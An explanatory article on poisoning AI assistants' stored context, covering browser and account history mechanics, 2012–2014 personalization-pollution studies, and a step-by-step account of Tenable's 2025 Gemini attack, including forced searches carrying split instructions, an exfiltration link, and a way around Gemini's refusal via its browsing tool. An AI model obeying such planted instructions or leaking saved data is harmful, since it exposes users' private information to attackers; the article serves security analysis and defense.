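# Poisoned Browsing History in AI Assistants and the Risk of Stored Context That Never Expires

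## How browsing records reach an AI assistant

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. At first, these assistants relied mostly on what the user typed into the conversation. Their developers have since given them access to the user's past searches, visited pages, watched videos and email, as well as notes the assistant wrote in earlier sessions. Someone who asks for a holiday suggestion today may get an answer influenced by a search from last spring.

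History poisoning means adding records that the user did not create to the user's history, to make a system that reads the history behave incorrectly. Older papers on search engines and video sites call this "pollution". It is possible because these records are a by-product of traffic. A browser records that a page loaded and a server records that a query arrived, but neither record shows that a person intended it.

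"History" covers three easily confused stores: the browser's list of visited pages, the activity log a service keeps in the user's account, and the assistant memory, meaning the notes the assistant writes about the user for later sessions. Stored context is the general term for all three. They are kept in different places and filled for different reasons, so a false record in one may never reach the others.

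### The browser's own history

A browser writes a record when it goes to a page. In Chrome, each address has an entry with its title, the time of the last visit, the number of visits and the number of times the user typed the address. Google's reference for extension developers, *chrome.history*, also describes a separate entry for each visit. That entry holds the time of the visit, the visit that led to it, whether it happened on this device or was synced from another, and a "transition", a label for how the browser got there.

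A file in the source code of Chromium (2012), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, lists eleven of these labels. "Link" means the user clicked a link, and "typed" means they typed out the address. "Generated" means they typed something in the address bar and picked a suggestion that didn't look like an address, such as an offer to search for those words. There are also labels for submitted forms, reloads, and frames that automatically load advertisements inside a page.

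When a script on a page or a response from a server redirects the browser, Chromium adds a flag to the label the visit already has. Other flags show that the user went through the address bar or pressed the back button, or that the visit began or ended a chain of redirects. The database can therefore record a visit as a "link" and also record that a script on the page caused it.

The labels and flags help to some extent in telling real visits from forced ones, but they are incomplete. A form that a script submits may not get the form label. A comment in the Chromium file describes the flag for server redirects as inaccurate and marks it for removal. The interface for extensions returns each visit's label but not its flags, so a program reading history through it can't tell a script's redirect from an ordinary click. An assistant that receives only titles and addresses gets neither labels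 nor flags.

The user adds entries to the browsing history by visiting pages, and any of those pages can add more by sending the browser to another address. An extension with the history permission can also add an address directly, and Chrome then records the current time and labels the visit "link", as though the user had clicked a link. An older version of Chromium's code separately recorded whether a visit came from the user's browsing, an extension, synchronization, or an import from another browser. Synchronization also copies visits between devices. Each synced entry in Chromium's format represents roughly one navigation with its full chain of redirects, so a visit that a page forced on a laptop can appear in the history on a phone.

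Even this bare list contains text by strangers, since a page's owner chooses both the title and the address. When the user turns on Chrome's optional AI history search, Chrome also saves the contents of each page on the device, according to Google's *Search your browsing history in Chrome with AI*. When the user enters a query, Chrome sends Google up to three best matches along with their page contents. The saved text dates from the day of the visit, so if the owner later cleans up the page, the old version stays in the history.

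### The account's activity log

The activity log is stored on the company's servers and grows when a service receives requests from a signed-in user. A setting called Web & App Activity used to govern Google's log, but Google is now moving Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News to a new setting, Search Services History, over several months. Chrome, YouTube and the Gemini app keep their histories under other settings, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*.

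Besides queries, Google saves the results a user views, the ads they click, the answers that AI Mode (the conversational form of Google Search) generates, and information from sites they visit through Search, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. It also saves the language, device type, approximate location and referrer, which is the page a request came from. Google keeps all this for a period the user picks, or indefinitely.

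A record is created when a request arrives with the user's sign-in. A search is a request to an ordinary web address that contains the query. So a page that can send the browser to that address can, in principle, make the user "search" for words that the page's owner chose. A 2025 attack on Gemini used this method. The referrer might reveal that a page triggered the search, but only if whatever reads the log later also checks the referrer.

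A browsing log can include other people's activity even without an attack. Google warns that this may happen on a shared device or in a browser with more than one account signed in. A system that treats every entry as a fact about one person can therefore mistake someone else's activity for the user's.

Google's *Find & control your Web & App Activity* describes a check box that includes Chrome history in the account's activity log. If the box is ticked, a forced visit can appear in both the browser's history and the account's log, and deleting it from the browser's history may leave the log's copy in place.

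### Assistant memory

ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI has since retired, had ChatGPT built in and let users opt in to "browser memories". OpenAI's help page on its data controls, *ChatGPT Atlas*, gives the most detailed account of how browsing turns into memory. As the user browsed, OpenAI's servers summarized the content of each page. Filters removed information such as bank account numbers and medical records, and blocked summaries altogether on certain sensitive sites. The system used the summaries to update a list of memories. It deleted the page text right after summarizing it, and deleted the summaries within seven days.

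Atlas turned a series of pages that had loaded in a browser into sentences about a person's habits and plans, with no visit times or transition labels. One of OpenAI's samples reads "The user uses EatingWell to find dinner recipes", and others have the user planning a trip to Big Sur or shopping for specialty tea. Only some of the samples name the sites they came from. Atlas must have kept a link between memories and visits, because deleting the browsing history also deleted the memories that came from it, but a model reading only the sentence would not have had that link.

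*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this step as a risk. Even a summarizer that works properly can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact. If the system later condenses a false entry into a general lesson, the entry may rank higher in retrieval and seem more authoritative than before. The survey's central question about writing to memory is whether the system checks the source of what it stores or accepts outside content "as if it were user-endorsed".

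A user can add to an assistant's memory by asking it to remember something, and the assistant also adds to it without being asked. Anyone whose text the assistant is reading at the time can influence what it saves.

Information can also be copied from one store to another. Google tells Gemini users that to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, they must disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information. If they do only one of these, a copy remains that Gemini may use. A record that is gone from the activity log can therefore remain in a chat where Gemini repeated it.

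### From a stored record to the model's input

No assistant reads the whole store each time. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that the Gemini 3 models have a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so the system has to select what the model reads.

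When Google first connected Gemini to users' search histories in March 2025, the model began by analyzing each prompt to determine whether the history could improve the answer (Citron, 2025, *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*). In the 2026 system, the model sends structured requests, called tool calls, to another program that searches the user's data. Part of that search uses "dense retrieval", which represents the meaning of each text as a long list of numbers and fetches the stored texts whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

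The system then picks out suitable pieces of what it found and synthesizes them into the model's working memory, a step Google calls "context packing." In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip and past reservations for the user's tastes, and it can also draw on earlier chats, Search queries and YouTube history. The selected pieces go into the context window with the request, and the model uses both to write its answer.

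Under this procedure, an attacker has to guess the topic of a future question and word the false record to resemble it. A false record about travel, for example, will probably go unread until the user asks about travel. The procedure also limits how well the user can trace a false record. The 2025 version of Gemini could show whether an answer drew on saved information, past chats or Search history. This helped somewhat when an answer looked odd, but it didn't identify the one search, out of thousands, that the user never made.

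### Why text of differing trust arrives in one stream

When the model starts to answer, its input may contain the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, a dozen retrieved records and the text of an open web page. These sources should have very different levels of authority over the assistant, but the model receives them all as a single sequence of tokens.

Makers put markers around the parts of the model's input and train the model to give the company's and the user's words more weight than the rest. The training helps, but it produces a learned tendency, not a guarantee. Databases have firmer protection, because a programmer can pass in text as a value that the database will never run as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Every token goes through the same computation, whoever wrote it, and can affect all the output that follows.

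Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. An attacker places instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else, and the model follows them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the assistant. Makers acknowledge the problem. Venkatachary reports work on making Gemini more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's help page *Codex Chrome extension* covers an add-on that lets its agent Codex work in the user's own Chrome, and it advises users to treat page content as untrusted.

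Browsing history makes the problem worse because it can attribute a stranger's words to the user. Text from an open web page can at least enter the prompt labeled as web content, and a developer can train the model to be wary of it. A forced search enters as one of the user's own searches, because the log recorded it that way before the model was involved. Training the model to give the user priority over web pages doesn't help with a record that is already labeled as the user's.

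### What the products read in late 2026

In March 2025, Google launched "Gemini with personalization", an opt-in experiment that read the user's Search history if Web & App Activity was on. It was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google's page for this kind of feature is now titled *Personal Intelligence*, after the system Google introduced in January 2026. With this system, Gemini can draw on Gmail and other Workspace apps, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from the Search services. These connections are off until the user turns them on.

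Personal Intelligence is also available in AI Mode, where users connect Gmail and Photos as sources. Google required Web & App Activity to be on for this as well. Separately, AI Mode can tailor its answers to a person's earlier searches if personalized recommendations are on. Google gives the example of using tennis to explain physics to someone who often searches for tennis.

The assistant in Chrome's side panel is still called Gemini in Chrome. It reads the current tab by default, and on a computer the user can share up to ten open tabs, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. On request, it also searches the user's synced Chrome history, for example to find a chicken recipe from last week. Google doesn't allow this in Incognito windows or for work or school accounts.

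An earlier version of Google's help pages said that Personal Intelligence, which reads the user's account, did not work in Gemini in Chrome, which reads whatever page is open. The two now work together. *Chrome can now pull autofill suggestions straight from Gmail* (Oberoi, 2026) reported on October 28 that Google was rolling out a form-filling feature in the United States to users who have both switched on. The feature can suggest order numbers, package tracking details and flight bookings from the user's email.

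OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the day the Atlas browser would stop working, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is no longer available. Atlas always kept its browser memories separate from ChatGPT's general memory. OpenAI cautions former users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing their ChatGPT memory settings deletes those browser memories.

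OpenAI's assistants can browse through the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser or through a Chrome extension. The built-in browser keeps its own browser state separate from Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, while the extension works inside the user's signed-in Chrome. Codex needs the user's permission for each request to use the browsing history there; OpenAI offers no "always allow" option for history and labels the feature an elevated risk. If the user agrees, relevant entries can become part of the model's context. Codex can also use its memories in Chrome if the user has turned them on.

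OpenAI warns there that a malicious page might lead Codex to copy the user's history somewhere it shouldn't go. That danger is real, but OpenAI doesn't mention that entries in the history might be false. Asking for permission each time does reduce the opportunity for poisoned history, since most tasks will never use the history, but a user who clicks "allow" is agreeing to let Codex read the history and has hardly checked what is in it.

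Microsoft and Perplexity also offer assistants built into browsers, called Copilot in Edge and Comet respectively. A finding about Gemini or Codex may not apply to these assistants, so each one needs its own test.

### The attacker, and the two kinds of false record

The attacker considered here controls a web page that the user visits, including its text, title, address and where it sends the browser next. The attacker has no access to the user's account, no malicious software on the device and no extension in the browser. They can't read the log to see whether a record was added, and can't know when the user will ask a question that brings it up.

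Lin and colleagues call this access "environment-only influence". They distinguish it from writing directly into the collection of texts that an agent retrieves from and from talking to the agent, both of which make an attack easier. A high reported success rate for someone who can edit the memory database is therefore weak evidence that the owner of a recipe site could succeed.

A web page can do more when an assistant browses for the user. Gemini in Chrome can carry out multi-step actions, and Codex can operate websites where the user is signed in. If such an agent follows an instruction on a page and runs a search in the user's browser, the search goes out under the user's sign-in, just as if the user had typed it. Chromium's transition labels have no value for a visit made by an AI agent, so a label for such visits would have to be stored elsewhere in the record.

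A false record has to get through three stages before it does any harm. In the write stage, some store has to save it. In the retrieval stage, the assistant has to fetch it, perhaps weeks later and for an unrelated task. In the use stage, it has to change what the assistant says or does. (Lin and colleagues divide the same path into four phases, with storing separate from writing, and add two more for the spread of a record between agents and for its removal.) The chance that an attack works from end to end is a product:

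P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieval, given write) × P(use, given retrieval)

If 60 percent of attempts place a record in the store, the assistant later fetches 30 percent of those records, and half of the fetched records change its behavior, the attack succeeds 9 percent of the time. An experimenter who puts the record into the prompt by hand would correctly report 50 percent, but only for the last stage. Lin and colleagues make this point about an experiment on instructions that lie dormant in memory, where the activation rate among stored records is not the success rate of the whole attack. The delay between stages also makes defense harder, because a check that examines one exchange at a time never covers both the writing of a record and its later use.

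False records come in two kinds. The first is a planted instruction, which tells the assistant what to do. Suppose a woman opens a page of knitting patterns, and a script on the page makes her browser run a search. The search text tells any assistant that reads it to recommend a certain online shop whenever she asks about presents. When she asks for gift ideas in December, the assistant retrieves the record, follows the instruction, and names the shop.

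A planted fact implies something untrue without giving the assistant an instruction. Suppose the same page instead runs three ordinary searches, for the fees, opening hours and customer reviews of an investment firm she has never heard of. When she later asks where to put her savings, the assistant finds what looks like weeks of interest in the firm and puts it at the top of the list. The assistant has worked as designed, but from misleading records.

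Google's own list of known faults shows that Gemini can easily draw wrong conclusions about a user from genuine records, without an attacker. Venkatachary describes Gemini taking a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets as a sign that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. The model also tends to treat a recorded transaction as final, and so misses that the buyer returned a book the next day.

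The two kinds call for different defenses. A filter can look for text in a search log that reads like an order to a machine, because people seldom search that way. But three searches about an investment firm look the same whether the woman or a script made them. Provenance, a record of who or what caused each entry, could distinguish them, but it tends to be lost between the browser's database and the model's input.

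## Experiments on polluted search and viewing histories, 2012–2014

Researchers planted false facts in people's search and viewing histories about a decade before anyone tried it on an AI assistant. They targeted ranking algorithms, which determine which search results, videos, products or advertisements a person sees first. Ranking algorithms of that period treated a recorded search as a sign of interest and adjusted their scores. They couldn't follow instructions written into a search, so these experiments planted only false facts.

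Planting searches in other people's account histories is almost as old as the histories themselves. Google started keeping searches in users' accounts on April 20, 2005, with a service described in Google's *My Search History* (2005). Within a month, the blogger Philipp Lenssen had put an invisible frame on a web page that made each signed-in visitor's browser send Google a search he had written. Search Engine Roundtable's *Force Google My Search History Data* (2005) reported the loophole, and Search Engine Watch's *Google My Search History Spam* demonstrated it on its own readers. Neither article tested whether the planted search changed anything the reader saw later.

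About six weeks after Lenssen's demonstration, Google began an experiment that ranked results by a person's past searches, so a forged history entry could now affect later results. Google (2005) gave the example of someone who often looked up music and would now get results about the instrument, not the fish, when searching for "bass". Konovalenko (2008), in *Injecting spam into Google Web History via I'm Feeling Lucky queries*, described another way to forge an entry, which needed one click on a link. The link ran a search that went straight to its top result, so the user's history recorded the attacker's search terms while the user landed on the attacker's page.

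### Cross-site request forgery

Lenssen's frame is an example of cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another. Browsers let any page do this because ordinary pages load pictures and other material from other sites. The browser also attaches the receiving site's cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognize a signed-in user. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) explains that the receiving site therefore treats the request as part of the user's own visit. The attacking page can't read the reply, but the request alone creates the record.

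The usual protection is a secret token. A site puts a hard-to-guess value into its own pages and rejects any request that lacks it.

Barth and colleagues also found the reverse attack, in which a page could quietly sign a visitor into Google under the attacker's account. Google would then save the visitor's searches to that account's history, where the attacker could read them.

### The three steps of a pollution attack

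Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, were the first to measure systematically what forged records do to personalized results. Their attack has three steps:

1. Model the personalization. The attacker works out how past activity affects what the service shows, from published papers or by experimenting with test accounts.
2. Choose the seed records. These are the searches or views that will push the service toward the attacker's target, ideally with as few false records as possible.
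3. Inject the seeds. The victim visits a page under the attacker's control, and the page forges the requests, in most cases while the victim is signed in to the service.

The attack required neither malware nor a browser flaw. The team tested it on Google Search, YouTube and Amazon, which used history in quite different ways.

### Google Search

Google's short-term personalization used the last few searches, so someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" would tend to see results for inexpensive maternity clothes. Its long-term personalization used the whole search history and had a weaker but more lasting effect.

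For the short-term attack, Xing and colleagues took one to three keywords from each target page's hidden description, leaving out any that a competing result also used. For example, they injected a search for "China wholesale" to promote the wholesaler DHgate in a search for "watch". For the long-term attack, they got about a hundred keywords related to the target from Google's advertising tool and picked 25 at random. Injecting 25 searches took about half a minute, because Google flagged anything much faster than 50 a minute as automated copying of its results.

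The team ran most of the tests on new accounts with no history. A search result that started on the first page counted as a success if it rose at all, while one from the second or third page had to reach the first.

| Result | Short-term attack | Long-term attack |
|---|---|---|
| First-page results that rose | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Lower results that reached the first page | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |
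| Second-ranked results that reached the top | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| Tenth-ranked results that rose at least one place | 62.8% | 22.7% |

Most of the pages that rose in the short-term test moved up only one or two places. Displacing the top-ranked page was very hard.

The long-term figures also reflect the best of up to 25 trials per target, each with a different random set of keywords. So 17 percent is the share of pages for which at least one set worked. That figure is fair for an attacker who runs the same trials on test accounts beforehand. An attacker who injected a single untested set would do worse, with a success rate that could be as low as 0.7 percent.

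The team measured the persistence of its long-term attack in searches, not time. After injecting the keywords, the team ran 20 more searches on unrelated trending topics and counted the attack as persistent if the target was still promoted at the end. In a follow-up with 100 successful cases, 72 percent of the pages were still promoted after 60 further searches. This is encouraging for an attacker, but a busy user might make 60 searches in a few days, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect would last for months. The short-term effect ended after four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first.

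The team then took attacks that had worked on new accounts and repeated them on the accounts of ten volunteers with long search histories. This time, 97.1 percent of the short-term attacks and 77.78 percent of the long-term attacks worked. These percentages look high because they exclude all attacks that had failed on new accounts. If the volunteers' results held for all the pages in the test, the short-term attack would succeed on an established account about 33 percent of the time and the long-term attack about 4.5 percent.

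An independent study supports the short-term result more than the long-term one. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues ran duplicate accounts side by side in late 2012 to separate personalization from Google's ordinary fluctuations. They too found that one search affected the next if it came within about ten minutes. But when they gave accounts the search habits of different age, income or ethnic groups, at 100 searches a day, they found no measurable effect on the results. Histories of clicks and visited pages made no difference either.

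Both findings can be true because Hannak and colleagues built up broad habits and tested them on popular queries, while Xing and colleagues picked keywords to promote one page for one query. Keeping the best of 25 trials also makes it more likely that chance movements in the ranking were counted as successes, though the 20 extra searches would have weeded out some of them. The evidence for a long-term effect on Google therefore comes from one team's carefully selected cases.

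### YouTube and Amazon

YouTube recommended videos that people with similar viewing histories had enjoyed, and it inferred enjoyment from how long they watched. The attacking page forged two requests for each seed video, one reporting that the user had started it and one making the viewing look long. YouTube never recommended a video the user had already seen. The attacker could therefore remove a competing video from the recommendations by forging only the request that reported a start.

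The attack worked on new accounts for all 100 channels that the team picked at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers. At least one promoted video appeared beside each of 114 test videos. The team also uploaded its own video, had recruits view it 68 times, and promoted it just as successfully. That video never appeared in the suggestions on unpolluted accounts.

Established accounts were harder to manipulate. The team polluted the accounts of 22 volunteers to promote a moderately popular channel, and each volunteer then watched three videos of their choice. Fourteen (64 percent) saw a promoted video beside each one. Ten volunteers shared their full histories. Longer histories tended to give more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 viewings still showed promoted videos nearly 80 percent of the time. The volunteers watched right after the attack, so it is unknown how long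 the effect lasted, though their histories showed that YouTube based recommendations on videos watched two weeks earlier.

Amazon kept the visitor's latest search and recently viewed products in browser cookies, so the attack worked even on people who weren't signed in. For 3,200 bestsellers, it put the target product on the visitor's personalized home page about 78 percent of the time. Gift cards were the main exception, at 5 percent, partly because any search for them brought up Amazon's own cards. In a test of 3,000 randomly chosen products, the attack worked less often for obscure ones, which Amazon could link to few other purchases. A planted search affected recommendations only until the user's next real search, because Amazon used only the latest one.

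All these figures measure what appeared on the screen. They don't show how many people would have clicked on a promoted page or bought a promoted product.

### Advertising profiles

In *Your Online Interests*, Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014) investigated how a website owner could make money by polluting visitors' browsing histories. A website earns more from advertisements when its visitors look like customers advertisers will pay extra to reach. If the owner loads pages about, say, insurance or university courses in hidden frames, the advertising network will record an interest the visitor never had, and advertisers will pay for the wrong audience.

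The team tested this on DoubleClick, Google's advertising exchange, with two ways of choosing ads. In re-marketing, a company shows ads to people who have already visited its site. In behavioral targeting, the exchange infers broad interests, such as health or sports, from the pages a person visits.

Meng and colleagues recorded a week of browsing by 619 users and replayed it in automated browsers, because polluting real visitors' histories would have raised ethical problems. They ran a polluted and a clean copy of each user at the same time from the same internet address. Both copies then visited a test website every hour for 50 hours.

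Re-marketing was easy to exploit. After one planted visit to an advertiser's site, that advertiser supplied an average of 56 percent of the advertisements, compared with less than 2 percent without pollution. The headline figure of 74 percent is the maximum for a single advertiser. With five advertisers, the average rose to 88 percent. Pollution had much less effect on behavioral targeting. The largest gain was 12 percentage points, for shopping, while health advertisements rose from 23 to 31 percent of the total. That gain lasted for the full 50 hours, the longest effect either team measured in elapsed time.

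The researchers also replayed the traces on 19 real websites, polluting the profile after each visit, and estimated the effect on revenue. Estimated revenue rose by an average of 2 percent with behavioral pollution, 30 percent with re-marketing pollution and 34 percent with both (33 percent in the paper's summary). With both methods, it more than doubled on two sites and hardly changed on several others. The researchers calculated these estimates from Google's published index of advertising prices, so nobody has shown that a site would receive the money.

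### Harder-to-spot records

Later researchers call these "profile pollution attacks" and study them mainly on recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) traces the idea to Xing and colleagues and distinguishes polluting a user's profile from poisoning the data a system learns from.

Researchers have since chosen the planted records more carefully. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) calls the 2013 choice of seeds a simple heuristic and computes which items to add, though it assumes the attacker has malicious software on the victim's device. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) allows only a few changes to each history and rewards changes that keep the usual pattern of activity. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender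 Systems*, Zhang et al. (2026) note that items chosen by calculation alone can look unnatural and be easy to detect, so their method also matches the user's normal behavior. A defense that looks for strange entries will therefore catch the crude attacks of 2013 more easily than these later ones.

### Who can stop a forged record

Xing and colleagues argue that only the service itself can defend against forged requests. Browsers try to keep websites from interfering with each other, but personalized services are designed to collect data about what people do on other sites. Google, for instance, recorded searches that users typed into boxes on other companies' pages. Forged requests arrive by the same route, which the service has deliberately left open. Secret tokens would close it, but the service would lose the data it was collecting that way.

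The argument was sound for its time but too strong as a general rule. The security company PortSwigger explains that browsers can now withhold cookies marked "Lax" from hidden requests and send them only when the user navigates the whole page to the other site. Later attacks therefore had to redirect the whole page. The service still needs a way to tell whether a request made through such a navigation can be trusted.

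Checks on the viewing record itself are easier to get around. YouTube could have compared the times of the two forged requests and ignored a long video that was apparently watched in a second. But the team found that a single two-second video could trigger recommendations for several long ones, so an attacker could forge a viewing of a video short enough to pass the check.

### A history that outlives the machine

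In a slide from *Personalized Search Under Attacks* (2012), Wenke Lee, a researcher on both projects, contrasted ordinary malicious software, which disappears when the user cleans the machine, with a polluted search history: "your history sticks with you!" The slide concerned thieves who used stolen sign-in cookies to add clicks to a victim's history, which takes more access than a web page has. Its attack lifetimes of two years for Google and 25 for Bing applied to users who had ticked a box to stay signed in, and they don't show that a false record would affect rankings for that long.

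Lee made the same point about search histories more generally in a Georgia Tech forecast that listed "Search History Poisoning" among coming threats. According to Threatpost's *Attackers to Exploit Search Personalization, Supply Chains* (2012), the forecast also covered cross-site request forgery, and Lee warned that victims would get the malicious results wherever they signed in.

The warning applies to Google and YouTube, which kept the history in the account, but not to Amazon's recommendations, which a user could escape by switching browsers. Even on Google, a record could stay in the log long after it stopped affecting results, since short-term personalization had a ten-minute limit. An assistant that searches the log by topic could bring such a record back into use if the service hasn't deleted it.

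## The 2025 attack on Gemini through search history

On April 4, 2025, three weeks after Google began letting Gemini read users' Search histories, the security company Tenable told Google that a web page could plant instructions in that history and that Gemini would follow them. Tenable's technical advisory, *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, credits the discovery to Liv Matan. *The Trifecta*, a longer Tenable report from September 30, 2025, describes the obstacles the researchers met and a second flaw that could have made the first more dangerous.

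The 2025 attack on Gemini let the owner of a web page tell the assistant what to do with a visitor's private information, while the 2013 attack on Google Search could only move pages up or down in the results.

The attack could reach only people who had opted in to the experimental feature and selected it from Gemini's model menu. As Citron noted at the launch, Google had not yet opened the feature to people under 18 or to Workspace and education accounts.

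### How the page planted a search

When the victim opened the attacker's page, a script began redirecting the browser to a Google search address containing the attacker's words, then cancelled the redirect about a tenth of a second later. By then the request had reached Google, which logged it as a search, but the results page had not finished loading. The script could repeat this with another search during the same visit.

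The attacker's script had to wait long enough for Google to receive the request before pulling the browser back, but not so long that the browser left for the results page, where the script could no longer run.

The researchers found that Google seemed to log a search only when the browser's main page navigated to it. A hidden frame, like the one Lenssen used in 2005, would have been simpler because the visible page could have stayed in place, but Google apparently wouldn't have logged the search. Tenable doesn't explain why. Browsers may have withheld the sign-in cookie from the framed request, as they now do with many cookies, which would have kept Google from connecting the search to an account. Or Google may have received the cookie and chosen not to log searches made in frames.

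Gemini didn't process logged searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers split their instructions over several searches. Because Gemini read the searches together and could combine them, the length limit on each one did little to limit the length of the whole message.

A long genuine history was another obstacle, since a few planted searches could get lost among thousands of real ones. The researchers flooded the history with many planted searches, which they say made the attack "much more reliable" against an active user. They don't say how Gemini chose which searches to read, but a simplified calculation shows why repetition would help. Suppose the instructions come in three parts, Gemini needs all three, and it reads any given search with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. If the log holds *n* copies of each part, the chance that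 Gemini reads at least one copy of all three is:

P = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³

With one copy of each part, the chance is one in a thousand. With 20 copies, it is about 68 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and a real system would probably select recent or relevant searches more often. Flooding also makes the attack easier to notice, because a victim who looked through their Google activity would find a long run of strange searches addressed to Gemini.

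### From the search log to a link

In Tenable's demonstration, one planted search addressed Gemini by name and told it to follow the instructions. Another defined a nonsense word as a stand-in for the user's "saved information", the part of Gemini's assistant memory that holds details such as the user's name and preferences. The third told Gemini to respond to "Hello" with a link whose address contained the nonsense word.

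When the user later greeted Gemini, it followed these instructions and replied with a link that read "Click here". The link's address contained the user's saved information in place of the nonsense word, and could also include the user's location. Clicking the link would have sent those details to the attacker as part of the web address.

The attack therefore used false entries in the activity log to extract real information from the assistant memory. The attacker never needed access to either store, because Gemini could read both and treated the planted searches as the user's own. Tenable identifies the underlying fault as the model's inability to distinguish searches the user had made from those a web page had injected.

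The trigger was "Hello", although Google intended Gemini to use the Search history only when it would help, and past searches seem unlikely to help answer a greeting. Gemini may have retrieved the history anyway, or it may have already loaded it earlier in the conversation. If a greeting alone was enough, an attacker didn't have to guess what the victim would ask about, and the retrieval stage offered much less protection than Google's description suggests.

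The link was the weakest part of the attack because the victim had to click it, and a link in reply to "Hello" is likely to make some people suspicious. Google had also restricted the use of links to take data out of Gemini. The researchers found that Gemini sent links through a google.com address, cut off suspicious answers, and sometimes refused to respond when it detected an injected instruction.

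### The second flaw, in the browsing tool

The researchers found a way to send the data out without the user clicking anything. Tenable's separate advisory, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, covers the tool that Gemini used to fetch and summarize web pages. If Gemini fetched an address that contained the user's details, whoever ran the server would receive those details in the request. Google's restrictions on links and images in Gemini's answers did not prevent this, because nothing had to appear in the answer.

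Gemini at first refused to send the saved information to an outside website, identifying the researchers' request as odd and possibly malicious. But its "Show thinking" feature displayed the model's intermediate steps, including the internal command it used to open a web page. The researchers then wrote a line directing Gemini to the saved information, followed by a request in the form of that command. This time Gemini filled in the details and fetched the address without asking the user to confirm. The researchers' server received the request, which contained a mock victim's data.

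Planted searches were a way to get instructions into Gemini, and the browsing tool was a way to get data out. Tenable says that the browsing flaw, combined with a successful injection, gave it a reliable way to extract data. In its written account, the planted searches produce a link, and the example for the browsing tool is a test prompt. The two flaws would plausibly have worked together, but the account doesn't include a run in which a planted search triggered the browsing tool.

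### Which history the attack poisoned

Much of the coverage misidentifies where the injected queries were stored. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* reported that the researchers injected queries into the victim's "Chrome search history", and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* referred to "browsing history". Both phrases come from Tenable's report, which uses them interchangeably.

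The Tenable advisory is more precise. It describes queries that Google logged in the victim's Google Search history, the activity log that the 2025 feature connected to Gemini. Nothing in the advisory suggests that Gemini read Chrome's own list of visited pages.

A user would therefore have had to check their Google account to find a planted search. Chrome's history list may not have contained it, because the script interrupted the page before it finished loading. The attack could in principle also have worked in another browser where the user was signed in to Google, but the researchers don't report trying one.

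### Sixteen weeks to a fix

Google confirmed receipt of Tenable's report within a day, classified the problem as an "Abuse Risk", and paid a bounty on April 10, six days after the report. The fix took much longer. Tenable asked for updates repeatedly through May and June, and Google replied that it was still working on the problem. In early July, as publication approached, Google asked for a 48-hour delay. On July 10 it was still mitigating the problem, and the next day it asked for two more weeks because of "very active mitigation work". Google gave details of the fix on July 25, and Tenable released the advisory the same day.

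| | Planted searches | Browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Google | April 4, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Bounty | April 10 | June 12 |
| Google's news of a fix | July 25 | June 18 |
| Successful retest listed by Tenable | None | June 19 |
| Tenable's rating | Medium | High |
| How the data would leave | User clicks a link | Gemini fetches an address |

Google fixed the browsing tool first, so from June 18 an attacker who had planted searches would have had to rely on the link again. For about nine weeks before that, both flaws were unpatched.

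Google responded to the planted-search attack by rolling the vulnerable model back to an earlier version. Tenable says this "minimized the immediate risk" and that Google continued to harden related personalization features. The advisory also credits, in general terms, Google's layered defenses against prompt injection.

A rollback changes only how the assistant reads the log. Neither of Tenable's accounts mentions a change to how Google records searches that a web page sets off, or a cleanup of searches planted earlier. If anyone had used the attack before July 2025, the planted text could have stayed in victims' search history until they deleted it or their chosen retention period ended. KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini*, which carries Tenable's press release, tells users that they needn't do anything. That advice is reasonable only if every later model ignores such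 text.

Google handled the other two flaws in Tenable's report in a similar way. For the first, it stopped the browsing tool from sending data out in response to indirect prompt injection. The second was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains server logs to the people who run cloud services. An outsider could write instructions into a log by sending the server a request, and Gemini then put a phishing link in its summary. Google stopped displaying clickable links in those summaries. In each case the reported fix limited what Gemini did after reading the false record, and outsiders could presumably still write to the logs.

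### The strength of the evidence

The demonstration is good evidence that the route existed. The researchers attacked a live product through a web page, without access to the victim's account or Gemini's database. The planted text passed all three stages: Google stored it, Gemini retrieved it, and it changed the answer. Tenable sells security products for AI systems and has an interest in alarming findings, but Google's bounty and rollback show that the company accepted the problem as real.

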